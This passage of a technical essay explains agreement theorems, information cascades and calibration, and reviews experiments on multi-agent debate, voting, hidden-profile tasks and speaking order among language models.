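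A knows that the cause is 1 or 2, so it gives a restart a 50% chance of working. B knows only that the cause isn't 4, so it gives 33%. Each can already work out the other's estimate. But B can't be sure that A knows B's estimate, because if the cause were 3, A wouldn't know whether B's estimate was 33% or 100%. So the posteriors aren't common knowledge, and the theorem doesn't apply.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied what happens when two such agents take turns stating their probabilities. Here the exchange takes four statements.

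| Statement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A: 50% | Nothing, because A would say 50% whatever the cause |
| B: 33% | Cause 4, because B would have said 100% |
| A: 50% | Cause 3, because A would now have said 0% |
| B: 50% | Nothing further, and the two agree |

A never changes its number, but B can rule out cause 3 after A's second statement, which it could not do after the first. If the cause were 3, A would have changed its number by then.

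Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that if each agent's evidence can take only finitely many forms, the exchange always ends in agreement. Each statement either rules out some possibilities or changes nothing, and there are only finitely many to rule out. Once neither agent's statements can rule out anything more, both posteriors are common knowledge and must be equal.

Several rounds can also reveal how much evidence is behind a probability. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with every possible bias of a coin equally likely and estimate the chance that the next toss will land heads. After k heads in n tosses, the correct answer is (k+1)/(n+2). One head in one toss and three heads in four both give 2/3, so a report of 2/3 doesn't show how many tosses the person saw.

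Suppose each agent saw either one toss or four, with equal probability, and doesn't know how many the other saw. A saw three heads and a tail, while B saw a single tail. In each round, they report at the same time.

| Round | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 57.1% |

In the second round, A would have said 48.0% if it had seen only one toss, and B would have said 44.8% if it had seen four. Each agent can therefore infer from the other's second report how many tosses the other saw, and both reach the correct answer for three heads and two tails. This answer is higher than either second-round report, so the agents are not averaging their reports.

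### When to stop the exchange

Two agents can state the same number several times while still learning from each other. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) give an example in which two agents take turns saying 25%, four times in total, and then both say 75%. Each repetition after the first rules out cases in which the speaker would have been certain by then. A system that stopped the exchange as soon as two statements matched would have recorded 25%, although the agents' combined evidence supported 75%.

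A long disagreement can end just as suddenly. The 1982 paper shows that, for any number of rounds, two rational agents can keep repeating different numbers for that long and then agree.

The 2023 paper proves that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the start of a rational exchange, unless an agent states 0% or 100% and the next statement differs. A transcript of numbers therefore can't show whether the agents reasoned correctly. Awaya and Krishna found the same for logs of actions. These examples depend on specially constructed priors, so they don't show how often real exchanges behave this way.

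### How long agreement takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that the time needed for approximate agreement doesn't depend on how much the two agents know. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, extend his result and give explicit limits for two Bayesian agents with a common prior. The limits use three quantities:

- ε is how close the agents must get.
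- δ is the acceptable chance that they don't get that close within the limit.
- d is how many numbers they are estimating, which is 1 for a yes-or-no question.

| What the agents exchange | Maximum number of messages | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Their full estimates | 3d/(ε²δ) | 3,000 for one number, 12,000 for four |
| The action each thinks best | 3/(2εδ) + 1 | 151 for any d |

The first limit follows from an argument about squared error. Each speaker has heard the previous statement and could match its accuracy by repeating it. If the speaker has reason to state a different number, the expected squared error falls by the expected squared gap between the two statements. As long as the chance that the agents are more than 0.1 apart exceeds 10%, each message reduces the expected squared error by more than 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001. That error starts no higher than 1, so this can't continue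 for more than about 1,000 messages. Collina and colleagues' limit is three times as high because they divide the acceptable chance of failure among three things that could go wrong.

For a yes-or-no question, the expected squared error after the first statement is at most 0.25, so the same argument gives a limit of about 250 messages. These limits are for the worst case, and the exchanges in the examples above were much shorter.

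When agents exchange actions, Collina and colleagues count them as agreeing once each expects the other's choice to yield at most ε less utility than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit on the number of disagreements is lower here because each one raises expected utility by an amount proportional to ε rather than ε².

This is a weak kind of agreement, and agents in a cascade have already reached it. If they all state their choices again, nobody learns anything. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes herding as essentially a false consensus about which action is best.

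Agents can do better than this without exchanging exact probabilities. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes a version of Aaronson's method with only three possible messages. An agent says "high" or "low" if its probability is above or below the public belief by more than a set margin, and "medium" otherwise.

The same messages would help a line of agents who each speak once. At q = 0.7 with a margin of five points, the agents would keep revealing their signals until one kind of signal led by four, and the group would be wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 15.5% with actions alone. The relative messages do better than the three fixed options discussed earlier because their meaning changes with the public belief. A developer could therefore post the group's current estimate and ask each agent whether its own evidence points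 above or below it. To calculate that estimate correctly from the messages received so far, the developer would need to know how precise the signals are.

### Calibration instead of full Bayesian reasoning

Exact Bayesian reasoning is usually infeasible when there are many possibilities. Collina and colleagues report that Aaronson found a way to approximate the exchange, but that the number of calculations it needs grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε. They replace Bayesian reasoning with conversation calibration, a condition that a developer can check against outcomes.

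To check it, the developer collects all the questions on which an agent said, for example, 70% in its second statement right after the other party said 40%. The event should have happened on 70% of those questions. The same must hold for every round and every pair of numbers. A Bayesian agent with a correct prior meets this condition over a long enough series, but an agent can also meet it without having a prior or fully using the conversation.

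If both parties are calibrated in this way over a long enough series of questions, they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) messages on all but a share δ of the questions. On the questions where they come this close, their final estimates have a lower squared error than either party's first estimates. Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that turns any predictive model into a calibrated participant. It keeps the model's first prediction on each question and uses the outcomes of past questions to choose the later ones.

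The result extends to groups if one agent is calibrated with respect to each of the others, who need only be calibrated with respect to that agent. This would suit a system with a coordinator. The limit for n agents is 2n/(ε²δ) messages, which is 20,000 for ten agents when ε and δ are both 0.1.

This approach requires the correct answer to each question to become known, so it suits repeated forecasts better than one-off research questions. Collina and colleagues suggest that it could help explain how debates between language models reach consensus. They note that these debates use natural language and don't rely on formal calibration conditions.

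### When agents agree and learn nothing

None of these results guarantees that the agents will reach the estimate their pooled evidence supports. Kong and Schoenebeck, like Frongillo and colleagues, illustrate this with an example equivalent to this one. Two agents each toss a fair coin in private and must estimate the probability that the coins match. Each says 50%, whichever way its own coin landed. They agree at once and their posteriors are common knowledge, so further rounds will not change them. But if one agent reports how its coin landed, the other knows whether the coins match.

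This is a false consensus, even though the agents have reasoned correctly. They are also calibrated, because the coins match half the time, so checking calibration would not reveal the problem.

The same thing can happen when a system divides documents between agents. Suppose one agent knows which of two versions of a code library a server runs, and another knows which version has a security flaw. If all the combinations are equally likely, each agent puts the chance that the server is vulnerable at 50%. To find out whether it is, they would have to exchange those facts, not just their estimates.

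Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that, in a mathematical sense, cases in which agreement differs from the pooled answer are rare. A small change to the coin example shows why. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, an agent whose coin landed heads reports a 51% chance of a match, and one whose coin landed tails reports 49%. The other agent can then infer how the coin landed and work out whether the two match. In practice, rounding to the nearest ten points would hide the difference, as would the random variation in a language model's stated confidence.

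Uncertainty about sources can create a false consensus even if each agent's evidence is useful by itself. Suppose there are two independent web pages, each a signal of precision 0.7. Two agents each read one at random, and both see evidence for H. The first says 70%. The second doesn't know whether they read the same page, so it says 75.3%, the figure given earlier for signals with a correlation of 0.5. The first agent then moves to 75.3%, and the exchange ends. If the agents had named their pages, they would have reached 70% if they had read the same page, or 84.5% if they had read different ones. As with a single coin, knowing which page one agent read is uninformative about the state unless it is combined with knowing which page the other read.

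### When agreement does mean that evidence has been pooled

The coins are informational complements, meaning they are worth more together than separately. Signals are informational substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already knows the other. One way to measure a signal's worth is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the answer that it removes. A yes-or-no question with even odds starts with one bit of uncertainty.

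| Evidence | First signal alone | Second signal alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent signals, q = 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.219 |
| Two copies of one signal, q = 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Two fair coins that may match | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Kong and Schoenebeck use a narrower definition of substitutes, in which the agents' evidence is conditionally independent given the answer, as in the 1992 cascade model. They prove that if each of n agents has at most ε bits of evidence that the conversation hasn't yet revealed, the group has at most nε bits left to reveal.

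The proof has two steps. First, if signals are conditionally independent, learning one cannot increase the value of another, so the value of all the remaining evidence is at most the sum of the values of its parts. Second, the conversation preserves conditional independence, because each statement depends only on the speaker's own evidence and what others have already said. The bound therefore holds after any number of statements.

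The guarantee weakens as the group grows. If a hundred agents each have 0.01 bits left, together they may have up to one bit left, which is all there is to know about a yes-or-no question. A large group that nearly agrees may therefore have left much of its evidence unused.

Frongillo and colleagues use a different condition, called rectangle substitutes. It requires that one agent's signal never reduce the expected squared error more for someone who already knows the other agent's signal than for someone who doesn't, whatever partial information the agents have already revealed. Two copies of one signal satisfy the condition, because the second adds nothing once the first is known. The two web pages violate it, because the agents don't know whether they read the same one. Conditionally independent signals can violate it too. For example, if the prior probability of H is 1%, a second independent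 signal of precision 0.7 reduces the expected squared error by more than the first did.

Under this condition, agents who nearly agree are also close to the pooled estimate. The argument is as follows:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If A's and B's estimates are close, they usually fall in the same interval, so B would learn little from being told which interval A's estimate is in.
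2. Someone who knew only that interval would learn little from A's full signal, because A's estimate can't be far from what they already expect.
3. Because the signals are substitutes, A's full signal is worth no more to B than to that person. B therefore has little to learn from A's evidence, and its estimate must already be close to the pooled one.

The guarantee is loose. If a quarter of the expected squared gap between the agents' estimates is at most ε, the expected squared distance from either estimate to the pooled one is at most 10ε^(1/3). To guarantee that the agents are typically within ten percentage points of the pooled estimate, the typical gap between their own estimates would have to be at most 0.006 percentage points. With a typical gap of six points, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Agents that report whole percentages therefore can't rely on this guarantee, though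 real exchanges may do much better than the worst case.

Squared error can also make a serious disagreement look small. Frongillo and colleagues give an example in which one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and another puts it at one in a hundred. They extend their theorem to other measures, including one under which such estimates are far apart.

### What agreement means for models with the same training

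Frongillo and colleagues call agents accurate when they are close to the estimate their pooled evidence supports. That estimate can still be wrong. If two models learned the same false claim in training, sharing all their evidence won't correct the error, because neither has evidence against it. Shared error therefore limits a group just as much when its members talk until they agree.

Aumann's theorem doesn't require the common prior to be correct. Suppose two copies of a model believe that suppliers' notices have a precision of 0.9, when it is really 0.7. Each copy reads a different, independent notice, and both notices favour H. Each copy gives H a probability of 90% before the exchange and 98.8% after it, but the two notices together support only 84.5%. The exchange doubled each copy's overstatement of the log-odds of H, from 1.35 to 2.70, even though both copies reasoned correctly from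 what they believed.

A calibration check would expose this mistake, because the copies would be right only 84.5% of the time when they reported 98.8% confidence. This is an advantage of Collina and colleagues' approach over the Bayesian theorems, which guarantee lower error on average only if the prior is right. The check would be less useful against a false claim that affects only one question, since calibration is an average over many.

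### Do copies of one model share a prior?

Copies of one model may come closer to sharing a prior than any two people do. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Two copies have received the same training, so nothing makes their beliefs differ before they see their prompts.

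If copies treat their shared training as a common prior, they can also count it only once. In the earlier example of ten copies that share a leaning towards H, each copy could subtract that leaning from the others' reports and reach the correct 30%.

Having the same weights is not enough, though, because the theorem requires a stable set of probabilities for the question and for everything either agent might see. A language model may give different answers to two wordings of the same question, and instructions to play a sceptic or an optimist can have the same effect as different priors.

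The agents must also know a good deal about each other. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. For example, it must be common knowledge what the prior is and that each agent updates it by Bayes' rule. Lederman argues that if any of the four is weakened in natural ways, people with common priors can disagree. A developer can tell two copies that they run on the same model, but each may still not know how the other would respond to particular evidence.

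Models from different companies are less likely to share a prior. Aumann notes that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately. If two models disagree only because their makers trained them to give different weight to the same report, a compromise between their probabilities adds no new evidence.

Two such models could still benefit from exchanging probabilities, because neither can list the training data behind its judgement. Each probability may convey some of that evidence when a rationale can't. Copies of one model gain much less from this, since they share nearly all of that evidence.

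### What goes wrong if agents are not Bayesian

In each round, the listener has to work out what the speaker would have said if its evidence had been different. This can mislead the listener if the speaker doesn't reason as expected. In the example of the failed service, suppose the cause is 3, and A repeats 50% out of habit instead of updating after B says 33%. B assumes that A would have said 0% if the cause were 3, so it rules out cause 3 and moves to 50%. The agents now agree that a restart has an even chance of working, although they could tell from their combined logs that it can't work. B would have been closer to the truth if it had ignored A's second statement and stayed at 33%.

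Aumann's conclusion that agents can't agree to disagree still holds for some agents who process information imperfectly. In a 1989 paper, Geanakoplos gives an exact condition for when it does. The agents must be "nondeluded", meaning that they never rule out what is actually true, and must also satisfy a technical condition called balance. An agent can meet both requirements while falling short of the standard model of knowledge. But a language model that invents a test result and rules out the truth because of it is deluded in this sense.

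Agents can also agree without learning from each other's evidence. Suppose two agents have h signals with a precision of 0.7, and both know the signals are independent. Each starts at 70%, and if they combine their evidence correctly, both reach 84.5%. Agents that average their numbers or copy each other stay at 70%. A developer could test whether a system pools evidence by giving the agents separate evidence for the same answer and checking whether their final probability is higher than either initial one.

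## What language models do when they read each other's reasoning

The agreement theorems assume that agents work out what each statement reveals about the speaker's evidence. Developers usually have language models follow a looser procedure called multi-agent debate. Several agents answer a question, read one another's responses, and answer again for one or more rounds. The group's answer is the one most agents give in the last round. If agents can correct one another's reasoning, this vote should be right more often than a vote on their first answers.

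### Agents that count answers

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) use a simple model to explain why debate may do no better than voting. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears, and answers again.

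Suppose an agent's weights add up to S and its belief in the right answer is p, so the right answer has a weight of Sp. The agent reads n answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer is m. On average, nm of those answers are right. The right answer then has an expected weight of Sp + nm out of a total of S + n, so

expected new belief = (Sp + nm) / (S + n)

If m = p, this equals p. Reading can raise or lower the agent's belief on a particular occasion, but on average it does not change it. A process with this property is called a martingale.

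The symmetry condition, m = p, requires an agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one model with the same prompt meet this condition at the start. If they all read one another, they add the same counts, so they continue to meet it in every round.

For example, suppose there are two options and each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 60%, so on average three of the five are right. If exactly three are right, the weights become 6 and 4, and the belief stays at 60%. The table shows the other cases, with the chance that a majority of the next five answers is right.

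| Right answers in round 1 | Probability | Belief after reading | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 16% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 68% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% | 84% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% | 94% |

The beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%, but the majority vote is right 68.3% of the time on the first answers and 66.7% after a round of reading. The first answers are independent, so individual errors partly cancel out in the vote. In the second round, all five agents have added the same counts, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them.

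In a mixed group, reading each other's reasoning pulls the better agents down as much in total as it pulls the weaker ones up. Suppose three agents have a belief of 80% and two have a belief of 30%, each with a total weight of 5. After one round, their expected beliefs are 70% and 45%, and the group's average is still 60%.

### What the counting rule leaves out

Choi and colleagues describe this update as Bayesian, but their agents learn only how the group tends to answer. Agents with separate evidence about the truth can do better by combining it. In the standard cascade model at q = 0.7, an agent with only its own signal gives the true state a probability of 70% when the signal is right and 30% when it is wrong, for an average of 58%. If two agents pool independent signals, the average rises to 63.8%.

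The counting model is therefore a fair description of copies that read the same prompt, since they have almost no separate evidence to pool, but a poor one of agents that have read different documents. Agents in the model also make the path repetition error described earlier, because they count second-round answers in full even though those answers already reflect the first round.

The model also contains no reasoning, so a sound argument has the same effect as a bare answer. The result is a useful baseline because it describes what debate would do if agents used only the conclusion of each response. If agents read full responses and their accuracy still doesn't change, the reasoning probably added little to the answers.

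### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a model, using questions from seven benchmarks that covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and judgements about which response people would prefer. The main results come from two small models released in 2024. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read every other agent's response.

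| | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting did better than debate on average for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round, as the model predicts.

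Results differed widely between tasks. Qwen's whole deficit against voting came from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of debate left Qwen about a point ahead of voting and Llama about a point behind. In arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time without debate, 76% after two rounds and 67% after five, compared with 81% for a single agent. Neutral counting can't explain why a group would do worse than a single member, so reading each other's reasoning must have done harm in arithmetic. The cause could be bad arguments or something else, such as longer prompts.

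A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave similar results on two benchmarks. Two rounds of debate scored 0.3 points below voting on each. Giving the agents different roles, such as doctor and programmer, put debate two points ahead of voting in medicine but left it far behind in school mathematics.

Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group will almost certainly vote for the right answer, but only if that is the answer each agent is most likely to give. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make the group more likely to get it wrong. Debate could in principle help on such questions, because one agent with a good argument might persuade the rest, but only if the agents respond to the argument rather than to how many agents hold each answer.

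### Changes from right to wrong

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of three agents that gave reasons with their answers and debated for two rounds. Each agent ran on one of three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. Debate made the majority answer less accurate in 21 of 30 combinations of group and task. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell for all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. The largest drop was on general knowledge, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. A group with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on the same task.

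Across the debates, agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right, so debate lowered their average accuracy. In the counting model, these changes balance and average accuracy stays constant.

Wynn and colleagues also found that an agent was most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the others agreed with it. They take this as evidence of social influence, but switching can be sensible. If three agents have independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, and two of them disagree with the third, the third is right only 30% of the time. It should switch, even though it will sometimes lose a right answer.

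This defence works only if the other agents are about as reliable. GPT-4o-mini answered 82.6% of the general-knowledge questions correctly on its own, and Mistral answered 34.0%. A group with one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents scored 65.8% by voting but 58.8% after debate, even though the Mistral agents could read GPT-4o-mini's reasoning.

Wynn and colleagues then tried to discourage agreement for its own sake. They told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it should maximise its total. The prompt didn't significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases these changes increased.

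The experiment doesn't establish why the prompt failed. One plausible reason is that it contains no evidence about which answer is right. An agent that gives too much weight to its peers' agreement will follow them even if its only goal is to be right, so a stronger incentive to be accurate won't help. Alternatively, the payoff may have had little influence on the models because it was only a sentence in the prompt.

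### Giving right answers more influence

Debate can beat the counting model only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first tested an impractical version, in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 82.9% after five rounds, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. Agents that guessed repeatedly and kept only right answers would also improve, so this doesn't show that the agents learned much from one another.

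Their practical versions used the majority answer as a guide to the truth. Agents kept an answer that matched the previous round's majority in one version, and adopted the majority answer 30% of the time in the other. Both did better than ordinary debate, but neither matched the same model's 76.9% average from voting once.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that every answer counts equally. Their agents state a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer, and more confident answers have more influence. In the five-agent example, suppose each of the three right answers adds 1.2 to the weight for its side and each of the two wrong answers adds 0.7. The right answer's weight then goes from 3 out of 5 to 6.6 out of 10, so belief in it rises from 60% to 66%.

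The gain depends on agents being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If the reverse were true, the same rule would lead the group toward wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train agents to state their confidence accurately and to use other agents' scores.

Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two of the older models in the experiments above, and reported eight accuracy scores for each. Debate with confidence beat voting on all eight scores for Qwen and seven for Llama. The average gains were 1.6 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. Some of this could come from the extra training, so they also trained agents to combine answers without the reward for accurate confidence. When both versions started from the more diverse answers described next, the agents trained with that reward scored 2.0 points higher for Qwen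 and 1.3 for Llama.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the debate's starting answers without changing the counting rule. They sampled ten answers and kept five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one right starting answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

This selection can also remove right answers. If six of the ten samples are right and the other four give four different wrong answers, the chosen five contain only one right answer. Agents that count answers would then move towards the wrong ones. The proof that diversity helps assumes that a wider range of answers never lowers the chance of success, which this example makes doubtful. Debate from a diverse start scored below voting in five of 16 comparisons. Combining it with confidence beat voting in all 16, by about 2.4 points on average.

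*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the model so that agents respond to their own critique of what they have read, as well as to the number of peers who give each answer. An agent's expected belief in the right answer rises if its critique favours that answer more than its existing belief does.

In the running example, suppose the critique adds a weight of 2, of which 1.6 on average goes to the right answer. The expected weight of the right answer is then 3 + 3 + 1.6 = 7.6 out of 12, so belief in it rises from 60% to 63.3%. Later rounds help less, because each new critique is a smaller share of the accumulated weight. The agents' answers also become more alike as they read the same material, which reduces the effective number of voters. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve at first and then get worse.

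Models were trained on their own disagreements to improve the critique. In the first stage, a model solved a mathematics problem several times. In the second, it received two of its solutions, usually with different answers, and had to decide on a final answer. The training rewarded correct answers at both stages. The comparison model had similar training without the second stage.

Without the debate training, one round of debate among five agents changed the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, a small 2025 model, on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2% to 53.6%. After the training, debate raised it from 56.7% to 61.6%. The gain from debate was 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter one.

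These gains are over a vote on the five initial responses, but five agents that debate for one round write ten responses, so a vote on ten independent responses would be a fairer test. On the three competition benchmarks, a vote on 32 responses from the trained 8B model averaged 57.1%, compared with 52.7% for debate, though the vote used over three times as many responses. Training clearly made debate more useful, but debate may not be the best use of the extra computation.

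Both methods favoured correct answers, but Liu and colleagues gave models practice at telling good solutions from bad ones, while Wynn and colleagues only told them, in the payoff prompt, that correctness mattered.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) drop the symmetry condition. A leader agent first answers alone. If the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest uncertainty, it consults up to three other agents in order, stopping as soon as it is confident: one that challenges the answer, one that offers support, and an expert.

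The leader's belief need not match the average belief of the agents it consults, so the constant-expectation result doesn't apply. Improvement is therefore possible but not guaranteed. A leader with a total weight of 5 and a belief of 60% would rise to an expected 63.3% after reading one supporter with a belief of 80%, and fall to an expected 56.7% after reading one with a belief of 40%.

Yoa and colleagues prove that consultation improves accuracy under three further assumptions. Uncertain leaders must have some minimum chance of consulting an agent with a correct, informative response, and such a response must make the leader more accurate. When no such response appears, consultation must not reduce accuracy on average. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because agents in other experiments often gave up right answers.

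They tested the method on Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, which are also older models. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini scored 87.2% with this method, 86.4% with a vote on seven responses and 74.8% with ordinary debate. The method therefore beat voting by four problems, and on a graduate-level science test it won by 2.5 points, or about five questions. The reduction in computation is more convincing. On the mathematics problems, the method used about a fifth as many tokens (the word fragments that models produce) as voting and about a tenth as many as debate.

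Much of this saving seems to come from knowing when to consult others. On the same mathematics set, when answers were grouped by confidence, measured by word probabilities, 85.5% of the most confident group were right, compared with 50.9% of the least confident. An agent that consults others only when it is uncertain also has fewer chances to be talked out of a right answer.

### When each agent has different facts

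Most debate experiments give every agent the same question and no private evidence. Psychologists use a different test, called a hidden profile, to find out whether a group can pool separate facts. Every member knows some facts that favour a wrong option. Each also has private facts that point to the right option when the group combines them.

Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 such tasks for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth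 that a fire is blocking the truck. Once the agents combine these facts, only North Hill remains a good choice.

As in the coin example from the previous section, the private facts are more informative together than separately. The river level is a reason to avoid the bridge only if more water is coming. Exchanging probabilities would therefore be a poor way to solve the task, but agents that can write freely only need to state the facts they know.

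The agents didn't know that their information differed. Across 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 versions from 2025, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. Groups of GPT-5 agents set to minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than a single GPT-5 agent with all the facts, so a model that reasoned well alone could still fail to pool evidence in a group.

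Li and colleagues chose most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 usually solved them with all the facts and usually failed with only its share, so these rates don't estimate how often groups fail in ordinary work. The gap between the two conditions is the useful result, because it shows how much of the available evidence the groups didn't use.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues ran further tests with GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

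| Condition | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| Another agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Agents know that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Prompt tells agents to share all information | 46.7% |
| Every agent must reveal all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

A single agent with all the facts scored 73.3% on these tasks. The groups did even better once every fact had been shared, so their main difficulty was disclosing facts, not reasoning about them. Summaries didn't help, presumably because a summary can't include a fact that no agent has mentioned. Telling agents to share everything closed only part of the gap, which suggests that many still left facts out.

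More discussion didn't reliably help either. Accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with fifteen, then fell to 13.3% with twenty. Weaker models tended to agree on an option before the private facts came up, while the best ones noticed when a peer's fact was new to them and asked for more. Larger groups also did worse overall. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks.

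An agent can write a faithful rationale for why the shared facts favour East Town and still omit the one fact that only it knows. If a system relies on rationales to reveal private evidence, it would therefore help to ask agents for that evidence separately, before they start arguing for an answer.

### Answers with and without reasoning

Comparing debate with voting can't isolate the effect of reading peers' reasoning, because agents in a debate see both their peers' answers and the reasons for them. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a condition in which agents see only the answers.

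On the three hidden-profile tasks in the table, GPT-4.1 agents chose the right option only 0.8% of the time before discussion. If they had exchanged only answers, they would have seen almost unanimous support for wrong options and had no reason to change. The rise to 23.3% with discussion and 96.7% with forced disclosure must therefore have come from what agents wrote besides their answers. This is strong but indirect evidence that sharing facts others lack helps, but it doesn't show that arguments help agents who already have the same facts.

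When agents have the same facts, the evidence that sharing reasoning helps is weaker. Choi and colleagues found that individual accuracy stayed flat, as their answers-only model predicts. Liu and colleagues' trained agents did benefit from debate, but this may have been mainly because they saw other candidate answers. In mathematics, an agent can check a proposed answer without reading how anyone reached it.

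The experiment with spoken explanations described earlier made this comparison directly in people. A similar test for language models could start from one set of first responses and then have agents answer again under three conditions: alone, after seeing their peers' answers, and after seeing those answers with the reasoning. The first condition would show how many answers change just because agents are asked to reconsider.

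A researcher would need to count changes from wrong answers to right ones separately from changes from right to wrong. If agents can recognise sound reasoning, showing them each other's reasoning should increase the first kind of change more than the second. If they respond mainly to fluent writing, it should increase both. Average accuracy could hide this difference, because equal numbers of corrections and new errors would leave it unchanged.

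## How early movers can steer or protect a group

In most debate experiments, agents write their first answers at the same time. If they answer in turn instead, the first one or two can decide the group's answer, even if nobody intends it.

### A slightly better first agent

Suppose the first agent's signal has a precision of 0.71, everyone else's has a precision of 0.70, and all the agents know this. If the first agent chooses H, its action adds 0.90 to the log-odds. A second agent with an l signal can subtract only 0.85, so it also chooses H, as does everyone after it. The group's answer rests on a single signal and is right 71% of the time. If the first agent had been no better than the others, the group would have been right 84.5% of the time. (Tied agents follow their own signals in this section unless stated otherwise.)

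Bikhchandani and colleagues call such agents fashion leaders. For the group to benefit from having one go first, the leader's precision must exceed 0.845.

The harm is smaller if the better agent moves second. It then follows its own signal whatever the first agent did, so later agents learn both signals, and the group is right 81% of the time. If the better agent moves hundredth, a cascade has almost certainly begun, and the agent's small advantage makes no difference.

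An old rule for courts follows this logic. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from most junior to most senior. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still use similar voting orders. The rule delays cascades but doesn't prevent them. A later agent will act against a cascade only if its own signal outweighs what it has learned from all the earlier actions.

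Some stubbornness among early agents can help for a similar reason. Suppose agents toss a coin when their evidence is evenly balanced, but the second agent slightly overrates its own signal and the others know this. The second agent then always follows its own signal, so its action reveals that signal. If each signal has a 70% chance of being correct (q = 0.7), this raises the group's accuracy from 75.3% to 80.6%.

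### Speaking order among language models

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found that teams of language models did better when the strongest member went first. Each team had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, and a majority vote of their final answers decided the team's answer. Across ten pairings of models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, teams were right 68.8% of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

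Speaking first also gave the stronger model more influence. On questions where the two models had disagreed when working alone and the team adopted one of their answers, the team chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last.

These results don't contradict the seniority rule, which protects the independent evidence of junior members. The two weaker agents were copies of one model with almost no sampling randomness, so letting them go first protected little more than one independent opinion. The stronger model was also much more accurate, answering correctly 62.3% of the time alone, compared with 41.3% for the weaker one.

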